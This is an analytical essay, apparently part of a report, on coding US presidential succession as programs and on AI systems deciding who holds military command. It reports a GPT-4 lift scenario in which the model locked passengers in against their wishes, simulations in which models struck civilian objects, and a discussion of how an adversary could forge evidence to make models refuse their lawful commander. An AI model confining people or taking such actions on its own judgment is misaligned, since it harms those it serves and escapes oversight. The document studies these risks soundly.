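The program below tracks who commands and what stage the dispute has reached. [P] marks an input that a person must supply. A declaration is "valid" if the vice president and at least eight of the fifteen department heads have agreed on it.

```
START   commander = president
        stage     = normal

WHEN a valid declaration of inability is sent [P]
 and stage = normal
        commander = vice president
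        stage     = transferred

WHEN the president sends a letter of recovery [P]
 and stage = transferred
        stage          = waiting
        objection_ends = time of the letter + 4 days
        >>> DISPUTED LINE <<<

WHEN a valid renewed declaration is sent [P]
 and stage = waiting and objection_ends has not passed
        commander = vice president
        stage     = congress
        vote_ends = 21 days after Congress receives it [P]
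                    (if Congress is not in session [P],
                     21 days after it must assemble)

WHEN objection_ends passes and stage = waiting
        commander = president
        stage     = normal

WHEN both houses have voted, or one has fallen short [P]
 and stage = congress
        IF two-thirds of each house find him unable
              stage = transferred
        ELSE  commander = president
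              stage     = normal

WHEN vote_ends passes and stage = congress
        commander = president
        stage     = normal
```

The two readings of the four-day gap differ in a single line:

```
VERSION A (he must wait)           commander = vice president
VERSION B (he returns at once)     commander = president
```

The contested case from the discussion of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment can serve as a test, with the renewed declaration made at ten o'clock.

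| Date and time | Event | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9:00 | The vice president and nine department heads declare the president unable | Vice president | Vice president |
| Thursday 4 March, 12:00 | The president writes that he has recovered | Vice president | President |
| **Friday 5 March, 15:00** | **Day two: both men send orders to the forces** | **Vice president** | **President** |
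| Sunday 7 March, 10:00 | The vice president and the nine heads renew their declaration | Vice president | Vice president |
| Thursday 18 March | The House votes 301 to 134 that he is unable | Vice president | Vice president |
| Monday 22 March | The Senate votes 64 to 36, three short of two-thirds | President | President |

The versions disagree for seventy hours, although both receive the same letters and neither contains a programming error. On Friday afternoon, a force running Version A rejects the president's order and carries out the vice president's, while a force running Version B does the opposite.

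A mathematical proof could not settle which version is right either, because a programmer could prove each one correct against its own reading. Formal methods can prove that code meets its specification, but *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that they cannot establish whether the specification matches what its makers intended.

Official summaries would not reliably help either. The summary page of *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale 2018), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, says that a president who sends the letter resumes office, though others may contest this. The body of the report finds that the amendment arguably requires a wait of at least four days. A programmer who read only the summary would probably write Version B. The CRS report *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential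 Inability, Part 1* (2024) describes the vice president as still acting as president during the four days, which is Version A.

Italian election law has a similar flaw in the rule that spreads seats among constituencies. Each sentence of the rule is clear, but the rule omits the order in which to carry out the steps. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, coded three readings of the rule and ran them on the votes of the 2022 general election. The program matched the official winners of 389 of the 391 seats it covered. Switching from the reading that officials use to the most direct reading of the text replaced four of the people elected with four others. Coppola argues that lawyers easily miss such gaps because they appear only when somebody runs the procedure.

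Coppola also warns that a court might not accept a reading that a computer can run. That applies to Version B, which conflicts with the drafting history. Version B would also let a president regain command repeatedly after losing it. Suppose the Senate had found the president unable on 22 March. He could send another letter the next morning, and Version B would put him back in command until the vice president and eight department heads answered. If they needed six hours each time, he would gain six hours of command with every letter.

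The word "valid" causes a worse problem. Under Version B the president regains all his powers at noon on Thursday, including the power to dismiss his cabinet. If he replaces most of it on Friday with deputies who refuse to sign, Sunday's declaration fails and he keeps command. Under Version A the dismissals have no effect, so the declaration succeeds. Whether the declaration is valid therefore depends on who was already commander, and the two forces could stay divided long after Sunday.

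Versions A and B share a loop: after losing in the Senate, the vice president and his allies could declare the president unable again the same afternoon and take command at once. A chapter of Brian Kalt's book on Section 4, *Part III Section 4 in “Practice”, 11 Other Questions*, treats repeated declarations by either side as a matter for careful thought. The president would have a short time to dismiss the signatories first, and the public would presumably object, but nothing in the program stops the cycle.

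An engineer who had to choose should use Version A. Another option is to run both versions and act only on orders that both accept. Some legal programming languages already support something like this. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), that returns a separate answer for each way of settling an ambiguity in a law. A benefits office could send such a case to a supervisor, but an automated force running both versions would have to refuse every order from either claimant for seventy hours, unless the two men agreed on it.

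### The line of succession as a second function

The first program assumes that the vice president is available. If he is not, section 19 applies. The function below returns the person who should act as president, and "current" means anyone already acting as president. For brevity, the function leaves out the end of the presidential term and the case of a president-elect who fails to qualify.

```
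FUNCTION acting_president(current)

  IF the president or vice president can serve [P]
        RETURN none            (the first program applies)

  IF current came from Congress and is alive and able [P]
        RETURN current

  FOR EACH of: Speaker, president pro tempore
     IF somebody holds the post [P]
     and meets the constitutional requirements
     and is alive and able [P]
     and has resigned the post and the seat in Congress [P]
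        RETURN that person

  IF current came from the cabinet and is alive and able [P]
        RETURN current

  FOR EACH of the fifteen secretaries, in order
     IF the Senate confirmed the secretary in time
     and the House has not impeached the secretary
     and the secretary meets the constitutional requirements
     and is alive and able [P]
     and has taken the oath [P]
        RETURN that person

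  RETURN nobody
```

The order of the blocks reproduces bumping. The function checks the congressional leaders first, then whether a cabinet officer is already acting as president, and then the other secretaries.

A program can check the unmarked conditions against records that officials made before the crisis. Five of the eight marked inputs concern whether a person is alive and able to serve, and section 19 doesn't specify who decides that. Going down the line of succession as far as the secretary of homeland security would require someone to decide it for nineteen people.

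Section 19 also sets no deadline for the Speaker to qualify, although the president pro tempore acts as president if the Speaker "fails to qualify". A person would give the Speaker time to write a letter of resignation, but a computer would find no letter and go on to the next name within a fraction of a second. If the president pro tempore resigned from the Senate one minute before the Speaker resigned from the House, the function would return the senator, and the Speaker could not displace him for the rest of the term. The programmer would have to invent a waiting period, during which nobody would be in command.

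Under the U.S. Code, the Senate has confirmed a secretary "in time" only if it did so before the president pro tempore, rather than the president, died, resigned or otherwise became unavailable. Suppose the president pro tempore dies in January, the Senate confirms a secretary of state in February, and an attack in March kills the president, the vice president and the Speaker before the Senate has chosen a new president pro tempore. A program that applies the law literally would skip the secretary of state and put the secretary of the treasury in command, which Congress probably did not intend.

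### A silent leader and a dead one

A succession program has to check who is alive over a communications network, and there is a mathematical limit on what it can learn that way. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson studied a group of computers that must all settle on the same answer, zero or one. Every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and the computers have no shared clock. One of them may stop working without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee both that the working computers never disagree and that they always reach a decision.

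A stopped computer and a slow one look the same from outside. Three command posts, for example, might have to agree on whether the president or the vice president is in command when two of them have reported and the third is silent. If the two wait for the third and it has stopped, they wait forever. If they decide without it and it was only slow, it may have been holding a message that would have changed the result, and may already have acted on it.

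The proof starts from a situation in which either answer is still possible. It then shows that delaying the right message at each step can keep both answers possible forever, so the group never decides. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of agreement. In practice, such delays rarely last long, and computer networks reach agreement all the time. But an enemy who jams communications can choose which messages to delay, and succession rules are meant for such moments.

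A known limit on delay changes the result. Suppose every message arrives within ten minutes and a healthy president always replies within five. A question takes up to ten minutes to reach him and his reply takes up to ten more to return, so if no reply has arrived after twenty-five minutes, something must have happened to him. Engineers call this cut-off a timeout. If the limit on delay is unknown, no timeout is long enough to be certain that something has happened to him.

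Even a reliable timeout would not settle who commands, because it cannot distinguish a dead president from one who is captive or under anaesthetic. Legally, the vice president becomes president as soon as the president dies, but if the president is only unable to serve, the vice president has no presidential power until somebody sends a declaration.

A timeout ensures that the force eventually reaches a decision, but that decision will sometimes be wrong. Three of the episodes already described show how much depends on the timeout's length.

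| Leader | What had happened | One-hour timeout | One-day timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1956 | Unconscious for six hours | Nixon takes over for most of the operation and recovery | No change, and nobody able to give orders for six hours |
| Gorbachev, 1991 | Alive, but cut off for about three days | Yanaev, one of the plotters, takes over the same evening | Yanaev takes over a day later |
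| Khamenei, 2026 | Dead, while officials said that he was alive | The council of three takes over after an hour | Nobody able to give orders until officials admit the death |

A short timeout would have helped in Washington and Tehran, but in Moscow any timeout shorter than Gorbachev's isolation would have been unsafe. The plotters controlled the telephone lines, so they could have deposed him just by keeping him silent until it expired.

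Engineers have two partial remedies for mistaken timeouts. One is to require a majority. If three of five command posts must agree on a commander, two rival groups cannot each choose one, because any two groups of three share at least one post. But if the network splits into groups smaller than three, none of them can choose a commander. Section 4 has a similar safeguard, since any two majorities of the same fifteen department heads overlap.

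The safeguard fails if people disagree about who is a member. In the earlier example of ten confirmed secretaries and five acting heads, the six who sign and the nine who refuse have no member in common, yet the six are a majority of the confirmed secretaries and the nine are a majority of all fifteen.

The other remedy is to number successive leaders. Each order carries its sender's number, and a machine rejects any order with a lower number than the highest it has received. If the secretary of state is commander 48 and the new Speaker becomes commander 49 at noon, a force that has received word of the change ignores anything the secretary signs at one o'clock, but a submarine that has not received word still obeys her. Somebody also has to issue the numbers, and that person would be the certifier.

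### Gaps that drafters can close

Some problems in these programs come only from missing words. A drafter could fill the four-day gap by adding that the vice president continues to act until the period ends and specifying the hour when it ends. Neale thinks a declaration must be received before it takes effect, but the Yale clinic writing for Just Security says sending it is enough. The drafter could choose between these rules in one sentence, and the Speaker could acknowledge each letter and state the time, as Neale suggests.

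Drafters could also specify whether a failed vote ends the dispute. The code above restores the president as soon as one house falls short, as Neale presumes would usually happen. Read literally, the amendment gives Congress the full twenty-one days to find the president unable, so a house that failed on the fifteenth day could perhaps try again on the twentieth. Other points drafters could fix include the limit on repeated declarations, the deadline for a Speaker to resign and the status of acting secretaries.

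Congress can change section 19 with an ordinary law, but rewriting Section 4 takes a constitutional amendment. A published Justice Department opinion would be quicker than an amendment, although a president who regained his powers under Version B could tell the department to withdraw it. Even copying the text into a program needs care. The amendment has "executive departments" in one place and "executive department" in another, and Justia's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution* prints "principle officers" for "principal officers". Readers correct such slips without noticing, but software that searches for an exact phrase might miss a clause.

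### Gaps that need a certifier

A program can't determine from the text of a law whether the president is alive. The law can only name a person to find out, specify how that person reports the answer, and provide a substitute in case that person can't be reached. American law does this well when the president has a vice president who is able to act, but not in the cases that the Twenty-fifth Amendment leaves out.

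A drafter could name substitute certifiers for those cases, but somebody would still have to certify each time. The substitutes could be lost in the same attack and need substitutes of their own. A long list makes it less likely that everyone on it is gone, but it also adds people who might answer differently. Two certifiers in separate bunkers could each believe that the other was dead and report different survivors. A strict order of priority among certifiers would help only after they were back in contact.

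The certifier may also be mistaken or lying. Lloyd Austin had the authority to take back his powers as secretary of defense when he felt well enough, and his doctors had no part in the decision. A program that checks a signature can't remove the risk of a false certification, because it is designed to avoid judging whether the certified fact is true. Requiring several signatures lowers the risk but slows the transfer.

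### Gaps that no text closes

Robert Kennedy's two cabinets are a different problem because two groups claim to be the certifiers named in the amendment. A register that stamped every letter on arrival might settle which side's letter came first, but not whether the president still had the power to dismiss the cabinet when he wrote his letter.

A programmer could freeze the list of department heads as of the last day nobody disputed it. That would stop a president from escaping a declaration by dismissing the signatories. But the frozen list would still include secretaries who had since died or resigned, and it would exclude replacements the Senate had since confirmed. The rivals could also disagree about which day was the last undisputed one.

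When it is disputed who can certify a successor, a court can be asked to decide, but its ruling can be disputed too. South Korea's court ruled on Han Duck-soo 87 days after he lost command. By then the dispute extended to the court itself, because Choi Sang-mok, whose own authority as acting president was in doubt, had appointed two of its judges. Venezuela's Tribunal ruled within hours, but anyone who thought that Edmundo González had won the 2024 election could reject the premise that Maduro's vice president had a presidency to take over.

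Kowalski's work on legislation offers a way to detect such a conflict. A program can include a constraint, a statement that must always be true, such as that the country never has two commanders in chief. When two people have claims that look valid, the constraint fails and the program reports a contradiction. In Kowalski's examples from the Nationality Act, the wording also indicates which conclusion to withhold. A succession law could do the same by stating that the earlier commander stays in command until the dispute ends. This would work in many cases, but it would reward a president who created a dispute to avoid losing power, and the rivals might not agree on who the earlier commander was.

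Such disputes end when enough officials accept one side. Hart argued in his later work that every legal system depends on an ultimate rule for recognising valid law, and that this rule exists only because officials follow it. Soviet commanders took part in that process in August 1991 by waiting to see whether the coup would succeed and keeping the plotters away from the nuclear forces. An automated force would have had to act on Yanaev's decree and the text of Article 127. If it had obeyed him, its weapons would have helped him win, and the programmer who coded the article would have determined which side the force supported before the coup began.

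## AI systems as interpreters of command authority

The relief crew at Foros doubted that Gorbachev was ill because nobody had cancelled his flight. A program built on Article 127 could not have used that evidence, because it could have checked only Yanaev's decree and the text of the constitution.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can make inferences like that. It can also read far more than a programmer would encode. Given the congressional debates, a model could probably find in seconds the statements about kidnapped presidents that the Clinton White House's lawyers missed. So an engineer might keep the precise rules in code and leave the rest to a model, which would receive the letters, the statute, the drafting history and the latest reports, and return the name of the person to obey.

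If different units ran different models, those models would have to agree on who holds command, or the country would again have two forces under different commanders. Researchers have measured how often models agree on what a rule requires, though they used everyday chatbot conversations rather than succession law.

### Five models and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an early constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A constitution here is a set of principles in ordinary language that a company uses to train a model. The researchers rewrote each principle as a command, for example that a response must minimise long-term risks for humanity. Five openly available models then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. These models were fairly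 small, with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

The researchers measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If a fraction *p* of the models finds that a reply complies with a rule, the entropy of their verdicts is

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

This is zero when all five models agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85 per cent. One of the two required responses to clearly recognise a right to universal equality, and the other required them to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

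The wording of such rules probably explains part of the disagreement. A reply about repairing a spreadsheet neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, so the verdict depends on whether silence counts as compliance. Programmers had to make a similar choice about whether to treat a president who did not respond as alive or dead. A language model also makes this choice, but not in a line of code that anyone can inspect.

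He and colleagues also describe a dialogue in which GPT-4, an older model, operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In the scenario, an earlier passenger had said that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm. The model had acted on one passenger's word about a government order, and an automated force could make the same mistake with a report that the president was dead.

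The study is weak evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would read the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, because they are much more capable than the five tested. They would probably agree more often on ordinary cases, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) suggests that they could still make mistakes on chains of exceptions like the one in Section 4. More fundamentally, some of the disputed questions have divided lawyers who had read everything relevant. A better model could weigh the arguments about whether a Speaker is an "Officer" more carefully, but two excellent models might still disagree, as judges do.

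### Rewriting the rule or fixing the method

The researchers tried two ways of reducing disagreement. In one experiment they left the rules unchanged and told the five models how to read them, using twelve methods based on the principles that American judges apply to statutes. For instance, a narrow method meant keeping close to the text, and a broad one meant considering the rule's purpose. Without instructions, all five models tended towards broad readings, though on some rules most of them favoured narrow ones.

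The team tested these methods on 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions. Many of the twelve methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Another of the five rules required that a response "clearly prefer human control", and a military developer would presumably want every model to interpret that rule the same way.

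In the other experiment, the researchers changed the rules instead. A small model proposed new wordings, and the team selected those that reduced disagreement among twelve readers. They also trained a version of the small model with a reward for agreement, which they reduced for heavy editing. Seven people checked five revisions for changes of meaning, and most found no substantial change.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
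|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect these rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Thought, expression and religion | Respect these freedoms | Include nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
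| Long-term risks | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop is impressive, but all twelve readers were the same model following the twelve methods in turn, so the experiment does not show that models from different companies would agree on the new wording.

The top three revisions also replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A reply about a spreadsheet neither opposes nor condones torture, so it clearly passes under the new rule. The new rule looks weaker, even if most of the seven people thought the meaning was unchanged. A similar process might replace "unable" with "unconscious", which every model could apply in the same way but which would exclude a captured president. Poff warned the House about this kind of rigidity in 1965. He et al. acknowledge that greater agreement does not guarantee that models follow the meaning the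 rule's makers intended.

Fixing the method of interpretation has a similar drawback. In the four-day dispute under Section 4, a model that considered only the text might put the president back in command at once, while one that gave weight to the drafting history would leave the vice president in charge. Whoever chose the method would therefore be choosing the commander, perhaps years in advance and without realising it. A higher court can correct a judge who misreads a law, but according to the study, AI training has no such safeguard. A force with two conflicting orders would also have little time for an appeal.

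Installing the same model in every system would make it easier to get them to agree on who holds command, but the copies could still differ because they would have received different messages after an attack. If they did agree, a single misreading would put the whole force under the wrong person, and anyone able to alter the model could choose that person.

### What the military tests measure

The main military tests of language models concern the laws of war. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. They graded the quality of the tactical decisions and then tested four further things:

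- compliance with the laws of war
- performance on limited hardware and under time pressure
- performance with missing or contradictory information
- the effect of having a model reason step by step before it answers

None of these tests concerns who may give the order.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the places where it could have broken it, compared with 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the small model to fit weaker hardware lowered its score to 7.5 per cent. Three of the nine models also served as graders, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

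The gap would matter in a succession crisis because a drone that has lost contact with headquarters can use only the model it carries. The weakest model might therefore have to determine who is in command. The small models were also slow. Before compression they took about half a minute per decision, and even after compression they met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

Li and colleagues found that models mostly broke the law because they didn't notice that a rule applied, and seldom because they noticed it and broke it anyway. A model might overlook a question of authority in the same way. An order from Malcolm Baldrige with the right codes and format would look like any other order unless something prompted the model to check whether he was president.

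The test with contradictory intelligence comes closest to a disputed succession. It replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. But those conflicts are about the battlefield. A model could be good at identifying the more reliable report of an enemy convoy and still mishandle two competing declarations about the president's health.

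In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) also tested how models choose targets. Three models acted for countries in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the same conclusion would apply to command authority if models turned out to differ as much in how they interpret it.

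A developer could build a test from the episodes in which the legal answer is clear. The model should reject Haig's claim in 1981, and also an order from Reagan's vice president before anyone had signed a declaration. Harder cases, such as the secretary of state and the new Speaker on day 10, would test whether the model identifies the law as unsettled. The developer should also vary irrelevant details, such as the claimant's party or the order in which the letters appear. A model whose answers changed with these details would be unsafe, however good its explanations were.

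### Proposals for limiting the machine's judgment

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. Leaders who plan a crime have always faced the risk that soldiers and officials will refuse to take part. Perfectly obedient machines, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would remove that risk. An agent that followed the law would have refused to treat Haig as commander in chief.

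The proposal helps less when the law is in dispute, as it is during the four days under Section 4. An agent bound to obey the law must choose an interpretation before it can decide whom to obey, so two agents equally bound by the law could take opposite sides.

The defence section of *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a way to leave the machine less to interpret. Officers would turn rules of engagement and mission plans into signed legal instruments that software can check. A registry would link each weapon to the officer accountable for it. That officer could delegate authority to subordinates and other machines, but each delegation would be narrower than the one above it. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock would compare the act with the signed instruments and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a commander. For some attacks, the mission plan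 could require separate approval from several officers.

The same section describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. A chip inside the drone stores some clauses of its mission plan and checks every manoeuvre against them, with or without a radio link. If headquarters cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the drone stops when the link returns. If the link never returns, the drone's authority ends at the plan's limits on area and time.

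The general instructions to Iran's units apparently had no expiry date, and the units were still firing missiles the day after the interim council restricted them. If their authority had lapsed after 24 hours unless renewed, most of the firing would have stopped without a new order. An expiry date makes a mistaken order less dangerous, but it also weakens a standing order meant to outlast the leadership, because an enemy would only have to isolate the forces until their permission ran out.

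The instruments trace authority down from an accountable officer at the top. They are much less useful when two people claim that position, and the defence section has no procedure for such a dispute. If the president and the vice president each signed an instrument replacing the other's choice of commander, both signatures would be genuine. The registry would still need a rule for which instrument to record, and whoever ran the registry would have become the certifier.

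Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that people should keep the task of interpretation, at least where lives depend on it. The paper is about agents built on language models that combine intelligence from many sensors and help manage battles. Commanders want these agents because they can act on a plain instruction. If told that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, an agent could break the job into steps, send drones for a closer look and compare the results with its memory of earlier missions. Davidovic argues that the same abilities move judgment from people to the machine, because the agent must work out what the commander meant and how much evidence is enough.

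This undermines the division of labour that Hart's theory seemed to offer, in which software handles the clear cases and people handle the doubtful ones. In the systems Davidovic describes, the model decides which cases are doubtful, and it must interpret even a written rule about when to consult a human. An agent asked to find out whether the president was still alive might decide that three silent radios and a damaged building were enough to certify the death, without referring the question to anyone.

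Davidovic accepts that humans need not make every decision, but thinks their judgment has to be close enough to the result to help explain it. People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, but by this standard that is not enough if nobody's intention explains why the force obeyed one claimant and not the other. Supervising the agent in real time does not solve this, because it works so fast and handles so much data that the supervisors would need another AI system to follow what it was doing.

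Relying on people is difficult in practice because an enemy can kill or isolate them, and fear of this led to predelegation. Davidovic considers banning AI agents from such roles but rejects a ban as unrealistic. A narrower rule might be easier to keep. Agents could gather evidence about who was alive, but a named person or a designated substitute would have to certify the result. After a successful attack, this rule would leave the force without a commander for a while, and standing orders would have to cover that period.

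*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a different danger, that a small group could use AI to seize power. It recommends, among other things, spreading control over military AI so that no single person directs enough of it to carry out a coup. This safeguard does not depend on any machine reading the law correctly. If the software in one part of the Soviet forces had accepted Yanaev's decree as valid, the other parts could still have resisted.

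Control is hard to divide at the top under American law, because the Constitution gives command of all the armed forces to the president. A sensible version would probably limit how many systems can act on a single order unless other officers take part. The president would remain in command but would again need the cooperation of others. Dividing control also makes the force more likely to split. In the four-day dispute, a unified force would obey one claimant, possibly the wrong one, while parts of a divided force might obey different claimants. Which is better depends on whether a coup or a civil war is the greater danger, and that could differ from one crisis to the next.

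### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Every weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

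That phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, since the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the surroundings. The senators of 1965 left "inability" undefined for much the same reason, but they also named the people who would apply the word.

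A weapon's autonomy depends partly on how a force chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A commander could presumably change that, so a dispute over who was in command could become a dispute over whether a person had to approve each strike.

The directive's definitions cover how a weapon selects and attacks its targets, but not whether the person who activated it had the authority to do so. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the definitions classify AI agents that plan operations and advise commanders. Software that told a headquarters which of two presidents to obey might never fire anything, so it might not count as a weapon system.

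On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether that left enough time to study the risks, including the risk that a foreign adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident. The deadline passed on 3 September. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* reported no public evidence of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

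Although the definitions are still unsettled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are already working to a timetable. If it became a combatant command, its commander would take orders under section 162 like other combatant commanders, but many of the forces under that commander would be machines.

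The June memorandum requires the new directive to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Unusually, it also defines the chain of command, as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes to achieve a lawful objective. An officer could normally apply this definition without trouble, but in a disputed succession people would disagree about what is "properly designated" and what is "lawful". A secretary of agriculture citing a classified annex and a Speaker citing an act of Congress could both claim proper designation, and the memorandum does not specify who would decide between them.

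Trump's national security AI memo makes commanders and agency heads responsible for the use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this with oversight by outside regulators. There is a good argument for relying on commanders, because they already answer for what their forces do and understand the weapons better than a regulator would. But an outside body could help when the top of the chain of command was in doubt, since everyone inside the chain would be reporting to one claimant or the other.

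The memorandum asks agencies to use AI from a variety of suppliers. This protects the military from depending on one company, but also makes it more likely that two units facing the same pair of letters would use different models to read them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The same memorandum made the rule on nuclear weapons less certain. In October 2024, the Biden administration's framework under its AI memorandum, NSM-25, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which, read naturally, includes the framework. It also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex might restore the ban, but the public cannot check this, just as it cannot check the secret continuity plans.

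A president's memorandum cannot repeal a statute, and Congress had addressed the subject in the defence authorisation act for 2025. The act declared a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It also mentions validating communications from command authorities, which is closely related to the problem of the two orders. But the act only states policy and sets no procedure or penalty. Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a political understanding, not a treaty.

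These rules all assume that everyone knows who the president is, so human control does not settle a disputed succession. During the four-day dispute, one officer could turn a key on the president's order while another refused because the vice president had forbidden it. Both officers would satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement. The requirement is useful because either officer could hesitate and make a telephone call before acting.

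### A developer's rule for illegitimate orders

AI companies have begun to write their own rules about authority. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets out whose instructions Claude should follow. If Claude has strong evidence that this chain of authority has broken down, for instance because someone has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage anything, try to escape or resist being shut down. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme military or political control. Anthropic's reasoning, which resembles O'Keefe's, is that such seizures have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that an AI's refusal to help could obstruct them as those people's refusal could.

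This is more guidance than the June memorandum gives, but it is not a succession rule. The chain it describes runs from Anthropic to the businesses and users who employ Claude, not from a president to a submarine. Claude is supposed to judge whether a political leader's power is legitimate by considering, among other things, whether he gained it by a fair process and remains accountable. Different models could apply these standards differently, as they could the standard "unable". The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised version built for the armed forces would not necessarily follow it.

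Such a rule might also clash with government policy. Under the White House memorandum, no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Officials could argue that a model trained to withdraw when its commander's authority is in doubt gives a private company a say in who commands the armed forces. They would have a point, since nobody elected the company. But a model that cannot refuse orders would serve anyone who gained control of it, including someone who had deposed the president.

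Becoming passive seems the safest default when a machine has good evidence of a coup, but in the four-day dispute it would deprive the lawful commander of the force, as would running both versions of the program. An enemy who learned of the rule could also try to trigger it. He might need only to forge enough evidence of a coup to make the machines stop accepting orders from their real commander, rather than forge an attack order that looks authentic.
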